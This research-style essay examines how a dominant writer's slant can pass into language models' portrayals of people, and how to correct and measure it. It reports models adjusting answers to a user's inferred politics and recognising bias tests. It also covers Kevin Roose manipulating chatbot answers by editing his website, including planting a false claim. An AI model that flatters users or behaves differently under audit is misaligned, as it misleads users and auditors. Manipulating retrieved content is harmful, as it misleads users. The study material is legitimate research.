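A model could reject every false claim and still give a slanted answer, because the pages might contain only true facts that favour one side. Yang and colleagues tested this with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, adding documents that argued for one side using verifiable claims. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that the sources supported the claims in all 252. Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question using only the five documents it received. GPT-5 mini, the LLM judge, scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

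| Added documents as a share of those arguing about the topic | Average score, supporting documents added | Average score, opposing documents added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

A score of +0.373 means that supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every 100 answers. The last column is the most informative because it compares answers to the same questions with documents added on opposite sides, which largely cancels out any leaning the model already had. Four models from other companies also shifted toward the added documents when the share of those documents was highest, though the size of the shift varied widely.

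The experiment is good evidence that a fairly small share of one-sided but accurate text can change the stance of an answer. The critic wrote 70% of the documents about Hale, far more than any share used in the experiment. However, the experiment's questions were about public issues rather than people, and the system searched a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small classifier labelled each of the 20 highest-ranked documents as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system gave the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. If it couldn't find enough of one kind, it looked further down the ranking, as far as the fiftieth document. They combined this with an instruction to weigh the best evidence on both sides. These are the average scores at the highest share of added documents:

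| What the system did | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Added the instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced the documents only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Did both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from balancing the documents. The instruction alone had less effect, presumably because it couldn't supply arguments missing from the five documents.

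For Hale, the same rule might select two of the critic's articles and three by other authors, which would raise the average tone of the pages from −0.8 to

(2 × −0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 5 = −0.2.

The rule improves the answer if the critic's accusation is false, but if the accusation is true, the rule replaces three articles of evidence with reports on a ribbon-cutting and a charity run. Yang and colleagues could reasonably aim for an average near zero because they chose questions with no generally accepted answer. The question of whether Hale steered contracts to a cousin does have an answer, and using equal numbers of pages for and against isn't a good way to find it.

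The rule also works only if someone other than the critic has written about an official. Otherwise, the system fills the empty places with the next pages in the ranking, and the model again reads five of the critic's articles.

Adding rival sources doesn't necessarily make an answer more accurate either. Li and colleagues, who collected the state media articles, asked four models 720 questions about which country 251 disputed territories belong to. The models retrieved articles either from one country's state media or from a pool covering all the countries that claimed the territory. Answers based on one country's media shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. Each model's answers were more consistent across languages when it used the pool.

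But the pooled articles also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. Across all the tests with state media, agreement fell in 8 of 16 cases, stayed about the same in 6 and rose in 2. Wikipedia is a debatable authority on who owns a disputed territory, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, date from 2024. Still, two governments' competing claims may be no more accurate than one government's, and the same may be true of what a search finds from Hale's critic and Hale's campaign manager.

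### The Kevin Roose case

Both training and search may have shaped what chatbots say about Kevin Roose. His two-hour conversation with Sydney, which he recounts in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, took place on Valentine's Day 2023. For months after he published his article about it, readers sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile to him. According to Longreads, one user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose and got a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

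Roose then edited his own website to improve what chatbots wrote about him, as he described in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). Within days, chatbots began to praise him and leave out the earlier negative coverage unless someone asked about it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*.

The speed of the change suggests that the chatbots found the new text through search. Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and developers usually test a new model before release, so text that Roose added to his website could hardly have reached a chatbot through training within days. A search could find the edited pages once a search engine had indexed them. Roose had also put an absurd false claim about himself on the site, and ChatGPT repeated it, though it labelled it as humorous. This is better evidence of retrieval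 than the change in tone, because ChatGPT is unlikely to have invented the same claim by chance, but it doesn't establish that the website caused the praise.

The hostile answers may have come from training. Llama 3 came out more than a year after the Sydney article, so its training text could have included the coverage. But a question about how a chatbot feels invites an emotional reply, and readers were probably more likely to send Roose a hostile answer than a dull one. Nobody seems to have repeatedly asked the same models the same questions before and after the edits, or tracked answers about a similar journalist who made no edits. Developers also update their chatbots often, which could have changed the answers during the same few days. Roose wrote that he couldn't be certain the change wasn't a coincidence.

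He is also widely covered, so a search for his name can draw on many pages. If his edits did change the answers, one author's pages can matter even for a well-known person, perhaps because someone's own website tends to rank highly in a search for their name. Hale's critic would have far fewer pages to compete with for a high ranking.

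## Correcting a skewed portrayal

Kevin Roose seems to have changed what chatbots wrote about him by editing his own website. Councillor Hale could try that too, but other people control the critic's articles, the training text and the model, and each of them can make a different kind of correction.

| What changes | Who can act | When an answer could change | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
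| The source | The author or publisher | Within days if the chatbot searches the web, otherwise when a developer trains a new model | A record that readers may need |
| The training text | The developer, or whoever supplies the text | When the developer trains a new model | Accurate documents that the filter also removes |
| The model's weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open model | When the edited model goes into use | Accuracy on related subjects |
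| The output | The company that runs the chatbot | As soon as it adds a block or an instruction | Deserved criticism, or any answer at all |

### Updating or removing old stories

Some newspapers let people ask for changes to old stories about themselves. Nieman Reports' *With Fresh Start, The Boston Globe Weighs News Value of Older Articles* describes one such scheme. A committee considers how serious the crime was, whether it was part of a pattern and whether the court dismissed the charges. It can then add an update, hide the article from search engines, remove the person's name or, in extreme cases, delete the story. Companies can't apply, and politicians, police officers and teachers must meet a higher standard.

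By September 2021, the committee had seen about 75 requests and acted on about half, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Into Oblivion* (2021). It helped a man the Globe had named about ten years earlier for allegedly kicking the door of a cash machine. Prosecutors had later dropped the charge. The managing editor of the Bangor Daily News in Maine said he would probably refuse a former town official who wanted an embarrassing story taken down.

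These schemes would therefore help the suspect whose arrest appeared in forty newspapers more than they would help Hale. That seems right, because if the critic is telling the truth, deleting the articles would destroy the only account of the contracts.

People also have to know that a scheme exists. Cleveland.com began accepting requests in 2018, but GBH's *From Cleveland to Boston, Newsrooms Revisit Old Stories* (2021) reports that Cleveland's Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, found no clients who had used the scheme. Cleveland.com later received $200,000 from Google to develop software that would find old reports of minor crimes without waiting for a request.

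Updating a news story is often more useful than delisting it, which means hiding it from search engines. If a newspaper adds that prosecutors dropped the charge, a chatbot that finds the page can report both that the person was charged and that the charge was dropped, and Wikipedia editors have a published source for the outcome. The Reynolds Journalism Institute describes the result of delisting as "obscurity, not erasure". The story stays on the newspaper's website, where a program that collects training text might still find it.

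Deborah Dwyer, who researches these policies, told Columbia Journalism Review that copies of a deleted story can survive in a scan of the printed page, in other companies' apps and in the LexisNexis news database. If one of the forty newspapers deleted its copy of the arrest story, the model's stance would move only from −0.447 to −0.444 under the shrinkage formula used earlier.

A removal policy can't add a story that a newspaper never wrote. If the local paper deleted its report on the late tax bill, it still wouldn't have covered the flood defences.

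### Why a trained model keeps the story

When a chatbot answers without searching, it relies on weights set during training rather than looking up the original article. Deleting the article from the web doesn't change those weights.

The next model may also learn from the deleted page, because developers train on stored copies of the web. The best-known store is Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that began in 2008. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the New York Times, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training mix at 60%. Common Crawl agreed to remove the newspaper's articles, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that they were still available. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, The Atlantic's investigation also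 found that none of the archive's content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers and says it can't simply edit a file after publication because its file format is immutable.

Publishers are pressing for deletion because of copyright, not fairness to the people in their stories. If they succeed, some portrayals could become more one-sided. The critic wrote 14 of the 20 documents about Hale. Suppose those 14 are blog posts and newspapers published four of the other six. Deleting the newspaper articles would leave 16 documents and raise the critic's share from 70% to 87.5%.

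### Filtering the training text

Developers can remove text before training starts. The Latvian company Tilde did this with state propaganda when it built TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first used blacklists to exclude websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the European Union. The remaining Russian text still included anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material, so the company used a program to sort the documents into 200 clusters based on the words they contained. It then removed the clusters with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, which held about 5% of the Russian documents.

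The blacklists target particular publishers, but the second filter removes text by subject. An independent Russian journalist's report on the war would probably fall in the same cluster as a government script about it and be removed with it. The filter could also remove a historian's account of Stalin's purges or a gay teenager's blog. The model would then learn about these subjects mainly from text in other languages, which has slants of its own. Critics of filtering can fairly object that whoever chooses the filter is also choosing how the model's view will be slanted.

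Leaving everything in isn't neutral either, because whoever publishes the most text then has the most influence. One of TildeOpen's sources was CulturaX, the dataset in which Waight and colleagues found so much Chinese state-coordinated text. Bergmanis and colleagues at least published their filtering criteria, so other people can see what they removed and argue about it.

Filtering is harder to justify when the skewed coverage is about one person. No media regulator has ruled on the blog by Hale's critic, and a developer has no practical way to check whether the critic is right. Removing all text about council contracts would also remove honest reporting about every other council's contracts.

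A developer could instead limit how many documents any one author contributes about any one person, without having to judge who is right. With a limit of two, the average tone of the text about Hale would rise from −0.50 to −0.05. But if the critic was the only reporter who examined the contracts, the limit would discard most of the evidence.

### Editing what a model has learned

Model editing changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. The fact has three parts, such as a book, the relation "author" and a name, and the edit replaces the last part.

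Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested whether such edits persist in ordinary conversation. They edited Llama 2 chat models to give new, mostly false answers to factual questions, such as naming Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*. Two of the methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the model's weights. Another, IKE, instead puts the new answer in the prompt with some examples. The table shows the share of questions for which the smaller model gave the new answer.

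| How the user asked | ROME | MEMIT | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original wording | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| In other words | 74.7% | 78.2% | 98.0% |
| After a related passage, using a pronoun for the subject | 21.3% | 39.6% | 83.5% |
| By questioning the new answer | 16.9% | 24.2% | 1.3% |

When the user questioned an answer edited with ROME, the model returned to its original answer 40.7% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original answer without erasing it. They also had GPT-4 chat with the model about 50 facts edited with MEMIT. The model returned to the original answer in 38% of the conversations and produced obvious hallucinations in 78%. In one conversation, it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a fictional character. Correcting one error about a person this way might therefore introduce new ones.

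Edits about popular subjects were less robust to rewording. Ma and colleagues grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and found that edits had a high success rate in every group when the questions kept their original wording. When they reworded the questions, success for popular subjects fell about 14% below the average with ROME and 11% below with MEMIT.

This is mildly encouraging, since corrections about people with little coverage may be more likely to last. But many of these edits may have worked because there was little to overwrite. Even when given examples, the unedited model could recall only 57% of the original answers in the dataset. An accusation from fourteen articles about Hale might be harder to correct than Hale's obscurity suggests. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models and methods may behave differently.

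A larger difficulty is that a developer can't correct a stance by replacing a single fact. A developer could change "convicted" to "acquitted", but an accurate answer that discusses only a person's contracts has no false statement to replace.

Unlearning is a related technique that tries to make a model behave as if it had never read certain text. If a developer made a model unlearn the critic's articles, the model would lose the facts about the contracts along with the loaded wording. If it unlearned everything about Hale, the chatbot might decline to answer questions about Hale or invent something. Unlearning is therefore a reasonable remedy for a private person who wants no description, but a poor way to make a description more balanced.

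### Blocking an answer

Companies can also block a model's output without changing the model. In one case about a person's wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint about the case in 2024.

A block can work immediately, but it can also hide a deserved warning about an official or information about someone else with the same name. It may not last either. Copilot's accusations against Martin Bernklau came back a few days after they disappeared. If the company blocks only descriptions of Hale, a landlord could still ask the model to score Hale out of ten.

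### Accuracy under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. They must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

noyb (2025) relied on this rule in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen with no criminal record. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of that was false, though ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine.

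Skewed coverage doesn't seem to have caused the false story about Holmen. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that noyb searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no basis for it. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after it began searching the web for information about people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports that Holmen and noyb still fear that the model retains it. Web search can quickly correct an answer about someone with no hostile coverage, but it could make the answer about Hale worse.

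The accuracy rule suits Holmen's complaint because he can point to a false sentence, which the councillor can't do if the tax bill was late. The GDPR also gives people a right to have incomplete data completed, which comes closer to the problem of the missing flood defences. But someone would have to decide what a complete account of a councillor's career includes.

European privacy law can restrict true information. Columbia Journalism Review reports that in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights upheld an order for the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* to replace a doctor's name with an X in its online archive. The doctor had killed two people while driving drunk in 1994, and a Belgian court had later cleared his record. The ruling protects a person from an old, accurate report but doesn't require anyone to make recent coverage more balanced.

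### Defamation suits in the United States

Defamation law also depends on falsehood. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The accusation was invented, but a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Tedone's *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (2026) gives the court's three grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't shown recoverable damages. The journalist had seen several warnings about errors and, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), knew within an hour and a half that the output was false.

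A more recent suit has progressed further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed him, because at this stage Starbuck only had to show that winning was possible. The judge left the new questions about AI for later.

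Starbuck had written to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. Because he is a public figure, he must eventually prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The letters may help him do that, so telling a company about a false answer can have some legal value even if the company doesn't fix the answer.

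Private people generally have to prove less fault than public figures do, but they may struggle to prove that anyone saw the statement or that it hurt them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued it. It is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. But a tenant rejected after a landlord's private chat with a chatbot may never learn why. Tedone points out that answers also vary from user to user, so it is hard to establish how many people saw a particular one.

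True statements can occasionally support a defamation claim if they imply something false. In *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978), which Adams cites on damages, a newspaper reported that a woman shot Ruth Nichols after finding her own husband with Nichols at Nichols's home. The newspaper left out that Nichols's husband and two neighbours were there too. Tennessee's highest court held that the report could be defamatory even if each sentence was accurate, because readers would infer an affair.

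A chatbot that reported an arrest but left out the dropped charge might create a similarly specific false impression. The councillor with the late tax bill would have a much weaker case, because omitting ten years of work on flood defences doesn't imply any particular false fact.

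## How to test whether a model inherits a dominant writer's slant

Councillor Hale would have a stronger case for any of these corrections with evidence that the critic's articles had changed the model's view. But no study seems to have measured how much of a writer's slant passes into a model's view of real people with little coverage, or compared people covered mainly by one writer with people covered by many.

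### What existing studies leave unmeasured

The correlations in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* concern policy issues rather than people, and they don't establish causation. Waight and colleagues and Graf and colleagues changed the training text, but their subjects were the Chinese government and large companies. In *f-INE* (2025), researchers added 50 slanted examples about a named person, such as Joe Biden, to a clean set of training conversations, then tried to trace the model's negative answers back to those examples. But Biden was already famous, so the model had plenty of other text about him.

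Research on memorisation covers obscure people but doesn't measure tone. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each biography up to 256 times. How well a model memorised a text depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Many of the biographies were lists of attributes such as nationality and birthday, which leave a writer little to slant.

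We don't know how much a model's tone toward a rarely mentioned person changes when one writer's tone changes, or how much other writers reduce the effect.

### A test with invented councillors

Researchers could measure inherited slant with invented councillors, because they would control all the text the model was given about them. Each councillor would have a similar list of facts, such as a late tax bill, a disputed contract and ten years of work on flood defences. Every document about a councillor would include all of that councillor's facts and differ only in wording.

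The researchers would randomly assign each councillor:

- a total of 5, 20, 80 or 320 documents
- a dominant writer who wrote 5%, 20% or 80% of them
- a tone of −0.8, 0 or +0.8 for that writer, while the other writers stay at +0.2

In some cases the "dominant" writer wrote only a minority of the documents, which is necessary for comparison. One writer can't have written 5% of five documents, which leaves 11 combinations of document count and share, or 33 with the three tones. With 40 councillors in each, the test needs 1,320 councillors and 152,400 documents, or about 61 million tokens at 400 tokens per document.

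An experiment of this size is feasible. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted 67.3 million tokens into the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. For each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they flipped a coin to decide which one to insert. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own version, which had otherwise processed the same text in the same order. Training once on a new document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, compared with its partner. For scientific papers repeated up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

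The partners are important because the model's predictions also changed on documents it had never processed. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues left out of training became about 4% more probable per token, presumably because the model had trained on many similar papers. Similarly, thousands of hostile articles about some councillors might make a model harsher toward all councillors. Using equal numbers of hostile and friendly writers, and comparing councillors within the same model, should remove most of this problem. The researchers should also ask the model about some councillors who appear in no documents, to see whether its general view of councillors has shifted.

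Researchers should measure tone before and after post-training. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the effect on the probability the model assigned to the documents remained after post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference in a model of similar size. These results may be compatible, since a model could still assign high probability to the critic's sentences while no longer expressing the critic's opinion.

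A second version of the test should vary which facts the dominant writer includes, since much of the slant in news comes from the choice of facts. For example, the dominant writer could leave out the flood defences while the other writers report them.

A third version of the test should separate the effect of a writer's share of the coverage from the effect of that writer's consistency. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that planted false facts in models by training them further on invented documents. Consistency and direct repetition of the false fact mattered more than how realistic or credible the documents seemed. One writer is usually more consistent than seven, so the test should include some councillors whom many writers accuse of the same thing. If the model describes them as harshly as it describes councillors covered mostly by one writer, repetition is the cause and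 having a single author doesn't matter.

*FictionalQA* provides invented material in several realistic web styles, which would work better than filling names into a template. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open model, included a modified version of that material in its pretraining text to study memorisation. Developers of a future open model could add material about invented councillors with little extra effort, which would give a much better idea of what happens in a full training run.

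### The regression

The researchers could then fit this equation to the results:

model tone = a + b × source tone + c × log n + d × (source tone × log n).

Here source tone is the dominant writer's tone, n is the total number of documents about the councillor, and the logarithm is to base 10. The pass-through is b + d × log n. Since log 1 is 0, b is the pass-through for someone with one document, and d is how much the pass-through changes with each tenfold increase in documents. If b is 0.1 and d is 0.2, the pass-through is 0.1 with one document, 0.3 with ten and 0.5 with a hundred. The coefficient a is the model's tone when the dominant writer is neutral and there is one document, and c is how much that tone changes with each tenfold increase in documents.

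The equation should be fitted separately for each share, because a writer with 80% of the documents should have more influence than one with 5%. If the writer's share stays the same, the pass-through in the shrinkage model (the writer's documents divided by k + n) rises with n and then levels off.

But a real critic's share of the documents probably falls as a person becomes better known. The critic might write 4 of the first 5 documents and 16 of the first 20, then stop while others keep writing. With k = 10, as before, the pass-through rises and then falls. The last column shows the straight line in log n that best fits these four values.

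| Documents | By the critic | Pass-through in the shrinkage model | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 80 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 320 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Someone who relied on the straight line would wrongly conclude that the person with five documents, rather than the person with 20, was the most exposed to the critic. This error matters most in observational studies, where share and number change together. The simplest solution is to estimate a separate pass-through for each range of n. This would also reveal a sudden jump like the one Gu and colleagues found in models' recall of invented people.

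The test would show the shape of this relationship better than its size in a commercial model. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that k grows with the training corpus, so 20 documents in 50 billion tokens may have far more effect than 20 in many trillions.

### Searching real training text

To measure how much real critics have influenced real models, researchers need a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training text, because tests with invented councillors can't show this. They could start with an official list of councillors and search the text for each name. A list from Wikidata would be less useful because it omits many councillors and often records little about the subjects it includes. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found that 62% of a random sample of Wikidata subjects had fewer than 20 recorded statements.

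Searching the training text is also better than counting web results. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Google results to match authors by fame, but warns that search engine indexing and shared names can distort the counts. As a check, the researchers also counted names in Dolma, a corpus used to train OLMo. Shared names are still a problem in a corpus, so someone would have to confirm that each document is about the right councillor.

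The researchers should then group copies of the same article. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for word-for-word overlaps of at least 40 words. This kind of search would find most reprints but could miss heavily rewritten ones. The researchers should keep two counts, one with copies and one without, because copies that remain after cleaning still affect the model.

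Identifying authors is harder. A website's address is a poor substitute for a byline, since a newspaper has many reporters and one critic may write for several sites. A writer's share also depends on whether one counts documents or words. In the web pages of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic text, eight web hosts supplied 33.4% of the tokens but only 4.5% of the documents. Similarly, a critic who writes long articles could write most of the words about an official but a minority of the documents.

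Language models can sometimes identify the author of an unsigned text. But when *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on peer reviews and Reddit comments, the cases where the model named no one were concentrated among less familiar authors, so it would probably do badly at identifying a local blogger. Researchers could instead group unsigned articles by site and check whether their conclusions hold both if each group has one author and if it has several.

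Finally, the researchers would compare councillors with similar records but different dominant writers. Suppose auditors criticised two councillors for the same number of missing receipts, but a hostile blogger wrote most of the coverage of one and a friendly local editor wrote most of the coverage of the other. If the model is consistently harsher toward the councillors covered by hostile bloggers across many such pairs, that is some evidence it has adopted the writers' views.

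### When the criticism is deserved

A simple regression on real people could find a large pass-through even if no critic had influenced the model. Suppose that writers describe corrupt officials with a tone of −0.8 and honest ones with +0.2. Suppose also that the model learned about the corruption only from court reports, and gives corrupt officials −0.4 and honest ones +0.1. The regression would give a pass-through of

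(0.1 − (−0.4)) / (0.2 − (−0.8)) = 0.5,

though the model learned nothing from the writers.

Matching officials by their records reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The hostile blogger may have found something the auditors missed, and the friendly editor's councillor may really be more honest. Matching also can't help if the official record is wrong.

A better method is to compare models that trained on different text about the same person. If the critic's blog is in one model's training text but not another's, the official's conduct can't explain a difference between the models, because the official is the same. The models may differ in other ways, so researchers would subtract the average difference for similar officials whose coverage is in both datasets. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* uses OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their training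 data do not overlap, so these models might be a good place to start. But small or old models may have learned too little about local officials to show an effect.

A high pass-through doesn't prove slant, because the model may have learned the truth from a fair critic. Johnson and colleagues warn that sentiment scores usually can't distinguish a neutral description of a death from loaded language about a neutral subject. So researchers should also list the facts in each answer, check them against the records and note which important facts are missing.

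The test with invented people can more clearly separate a model's response to facts from its response to wording. For some councillors, the researchers could keep the wording neutral and change the facts, for example by having a court convict one councillor of bribery and acquit another. A good model should respond strongly to the conviction and weakly to words like "scheme". A model that responded to neither would have a pass-through of zero, but it would also describe a convicted councillor as warmly as an acquitted one.

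### Asking the model

The researchers should ask the model for open-ended descriptions, ratings and choices, because a model that writes politely about everyone may still give some people low scores. For example, they might ask it to introduce a councillor briefly, rate the councillor's trustworthiness out of ten, and choose which of two councillors should chair a committee.

The order of the options can affect choices and rankings. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models judged job applications, credit files and medical cases that differed only in the name. In rankings, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race was 0.049. The difference between the two effects was too uncertain to establish that order matters more than race, but order clearly can't be ignored. Each councillor should therefore appear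 first half the time.

Rewording the instructions made no clear difference. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black and white applicants on the same applications, the effect on Black applicants' ratings was only −0.01 points. An initial comparison had suggested a drop of 0.32 points, but the Black and white applicants in it had different applications. Researchers could make the same mistake by asking one set of questions about councillors covered by hostile writers and another about those covered by friendly ones.

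Models also often detect that they are being tested. When the applications differed in only one detail, Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked everyone equally, whether the detail was race or a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually called it a fairness or bias test. A choice between two councillors with identical records could easily produce the same uninformative ties. It would be better to compare councillors with different records, balanced so that hostile writers cover good and bad records equally often.

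Who seems to be asking can matter even more. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models political survey questions. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Claiming to be an academic auditor changed it by at most five points, possibly because the models already assumed something similar. When asked who was probably asking the default questions, they answered a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time.

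These were survey questions, so the effect on descriptions of people may differ. But a test should still include several kinds of user, such as a landlord, a reporter and a supporter of the councillor. If every description becomes 0.2 more negative when a landlord asks, the pass-through stays the same. If the model halves every stance when a prompt looks like an audit, the measured pass-through is halved too, so the test understates the slant that ordinary users see.

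Researchers should count refusals instead of discarding them. Suppose a model would describe Hale with a tone of −0.6 half the time and 0 the other half, but refuses whenever the tone would be −0.6. The remaining answers average 0, although the average without refusals would have been −0.3. Recording the stated reason for each refusal, as *Frontier models need only one text* did, also helps distinguish a model that can't identify Hale from one that declines to discuss Hale because of a privacy rule.

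Each question needs repeated samples, but there is no standard number. According to *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), audits that repeat their queries use estimates from a pilot to plan how many more samples to take. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* used 72 versions of each statement and 30 samples of each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. For an estimate of pass-through, adding more people is often more useful. Suppose that the standard deviation of tone is 0.3 between people with the same kind of coverage and 0.5 between repeated answers about one person. The standard error of the average for 40 people is

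√((0.3² + 0.5² / r) / 40),

where r is the number of answers per person. It falls from 0.092 with one answer to 0.054 with ten, but only to 0.048 with a hundred. Doubling the number of people and keeping ten answers each would reduce it to 0.038.

### Testing with and without search

Asking the same questions with web search on and off helps separate what the model learned in training from what it found online. Search results change from day to day, so the researchers should save the pages the model used. For invented councillors, they would have to supply the pages themselves.

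They could then change the name above an article without changing its text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) describes experiments that hid, showed or swapped the names of news outlets, and found that the names substantially affected which stories models selected. If Hale's critic has more influence when the same article carries a newspaper's name, the model is responding to the apparent source as well as the accusation.

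The researchers should also measure whether repeated searches keep returning the same outlets. For every pair of answers, *Web search in Latin America* (2026) divides the number of outlets they share by the product of the numbers of outlets in each. The effective number of outlets is one divided by the average of these results. If every answer uses the same five outlets, each pair gives 5 / (5 × 5) = 0.2, so the effective number is 5.

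This measure can miss a critic who appears in every answer. If each answer uses the critic's blog and four outlets that no other answer uses, each pair of answers gives 1/25, and the effective number is 25, which looks very diverse even though the model read the critic every time. The researchers should also report how often each writer appears.

### Scoring the answers

LLM judges can score thousands of descriptions, but one judge isn't enough. The judges in the Grokipedia audit by Vlahos and colleagues differed greatly in strictness. A judge that scores every description 0.2 too low changes the regression's intercept, a, but not the pass-through, while one that rates nearly everything neutral makes the pass-through look too small. Researchers should use judges from several companies, report each one's results separately and hide the councillors' names so that the judges' own views of them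 don't affect the scores.

Researchers can test the whole procedure by planting an effect of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial differences to some of their rankings. They measured an added difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a difference of 0.10 from zero. If the councillor test could not detect a planted pass-through of 0.1, a result of "no effect" would not rule out an effect of that size.

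People should also score a sample, without knowing which kind of writer each councillor had. At least two people should score each text, because people disagree too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports that two annotators who labelled the policy stances of 200 training documents had an average agreement of 0.655, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.48 for financial policy to 0.89 for environmental protection.

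Random errors in scoring the source articles make the pass-through look smaller. If half of the variation in measured source tone is random error, a simple regression of model tone on source tone will yield only about half of the true pass-through.
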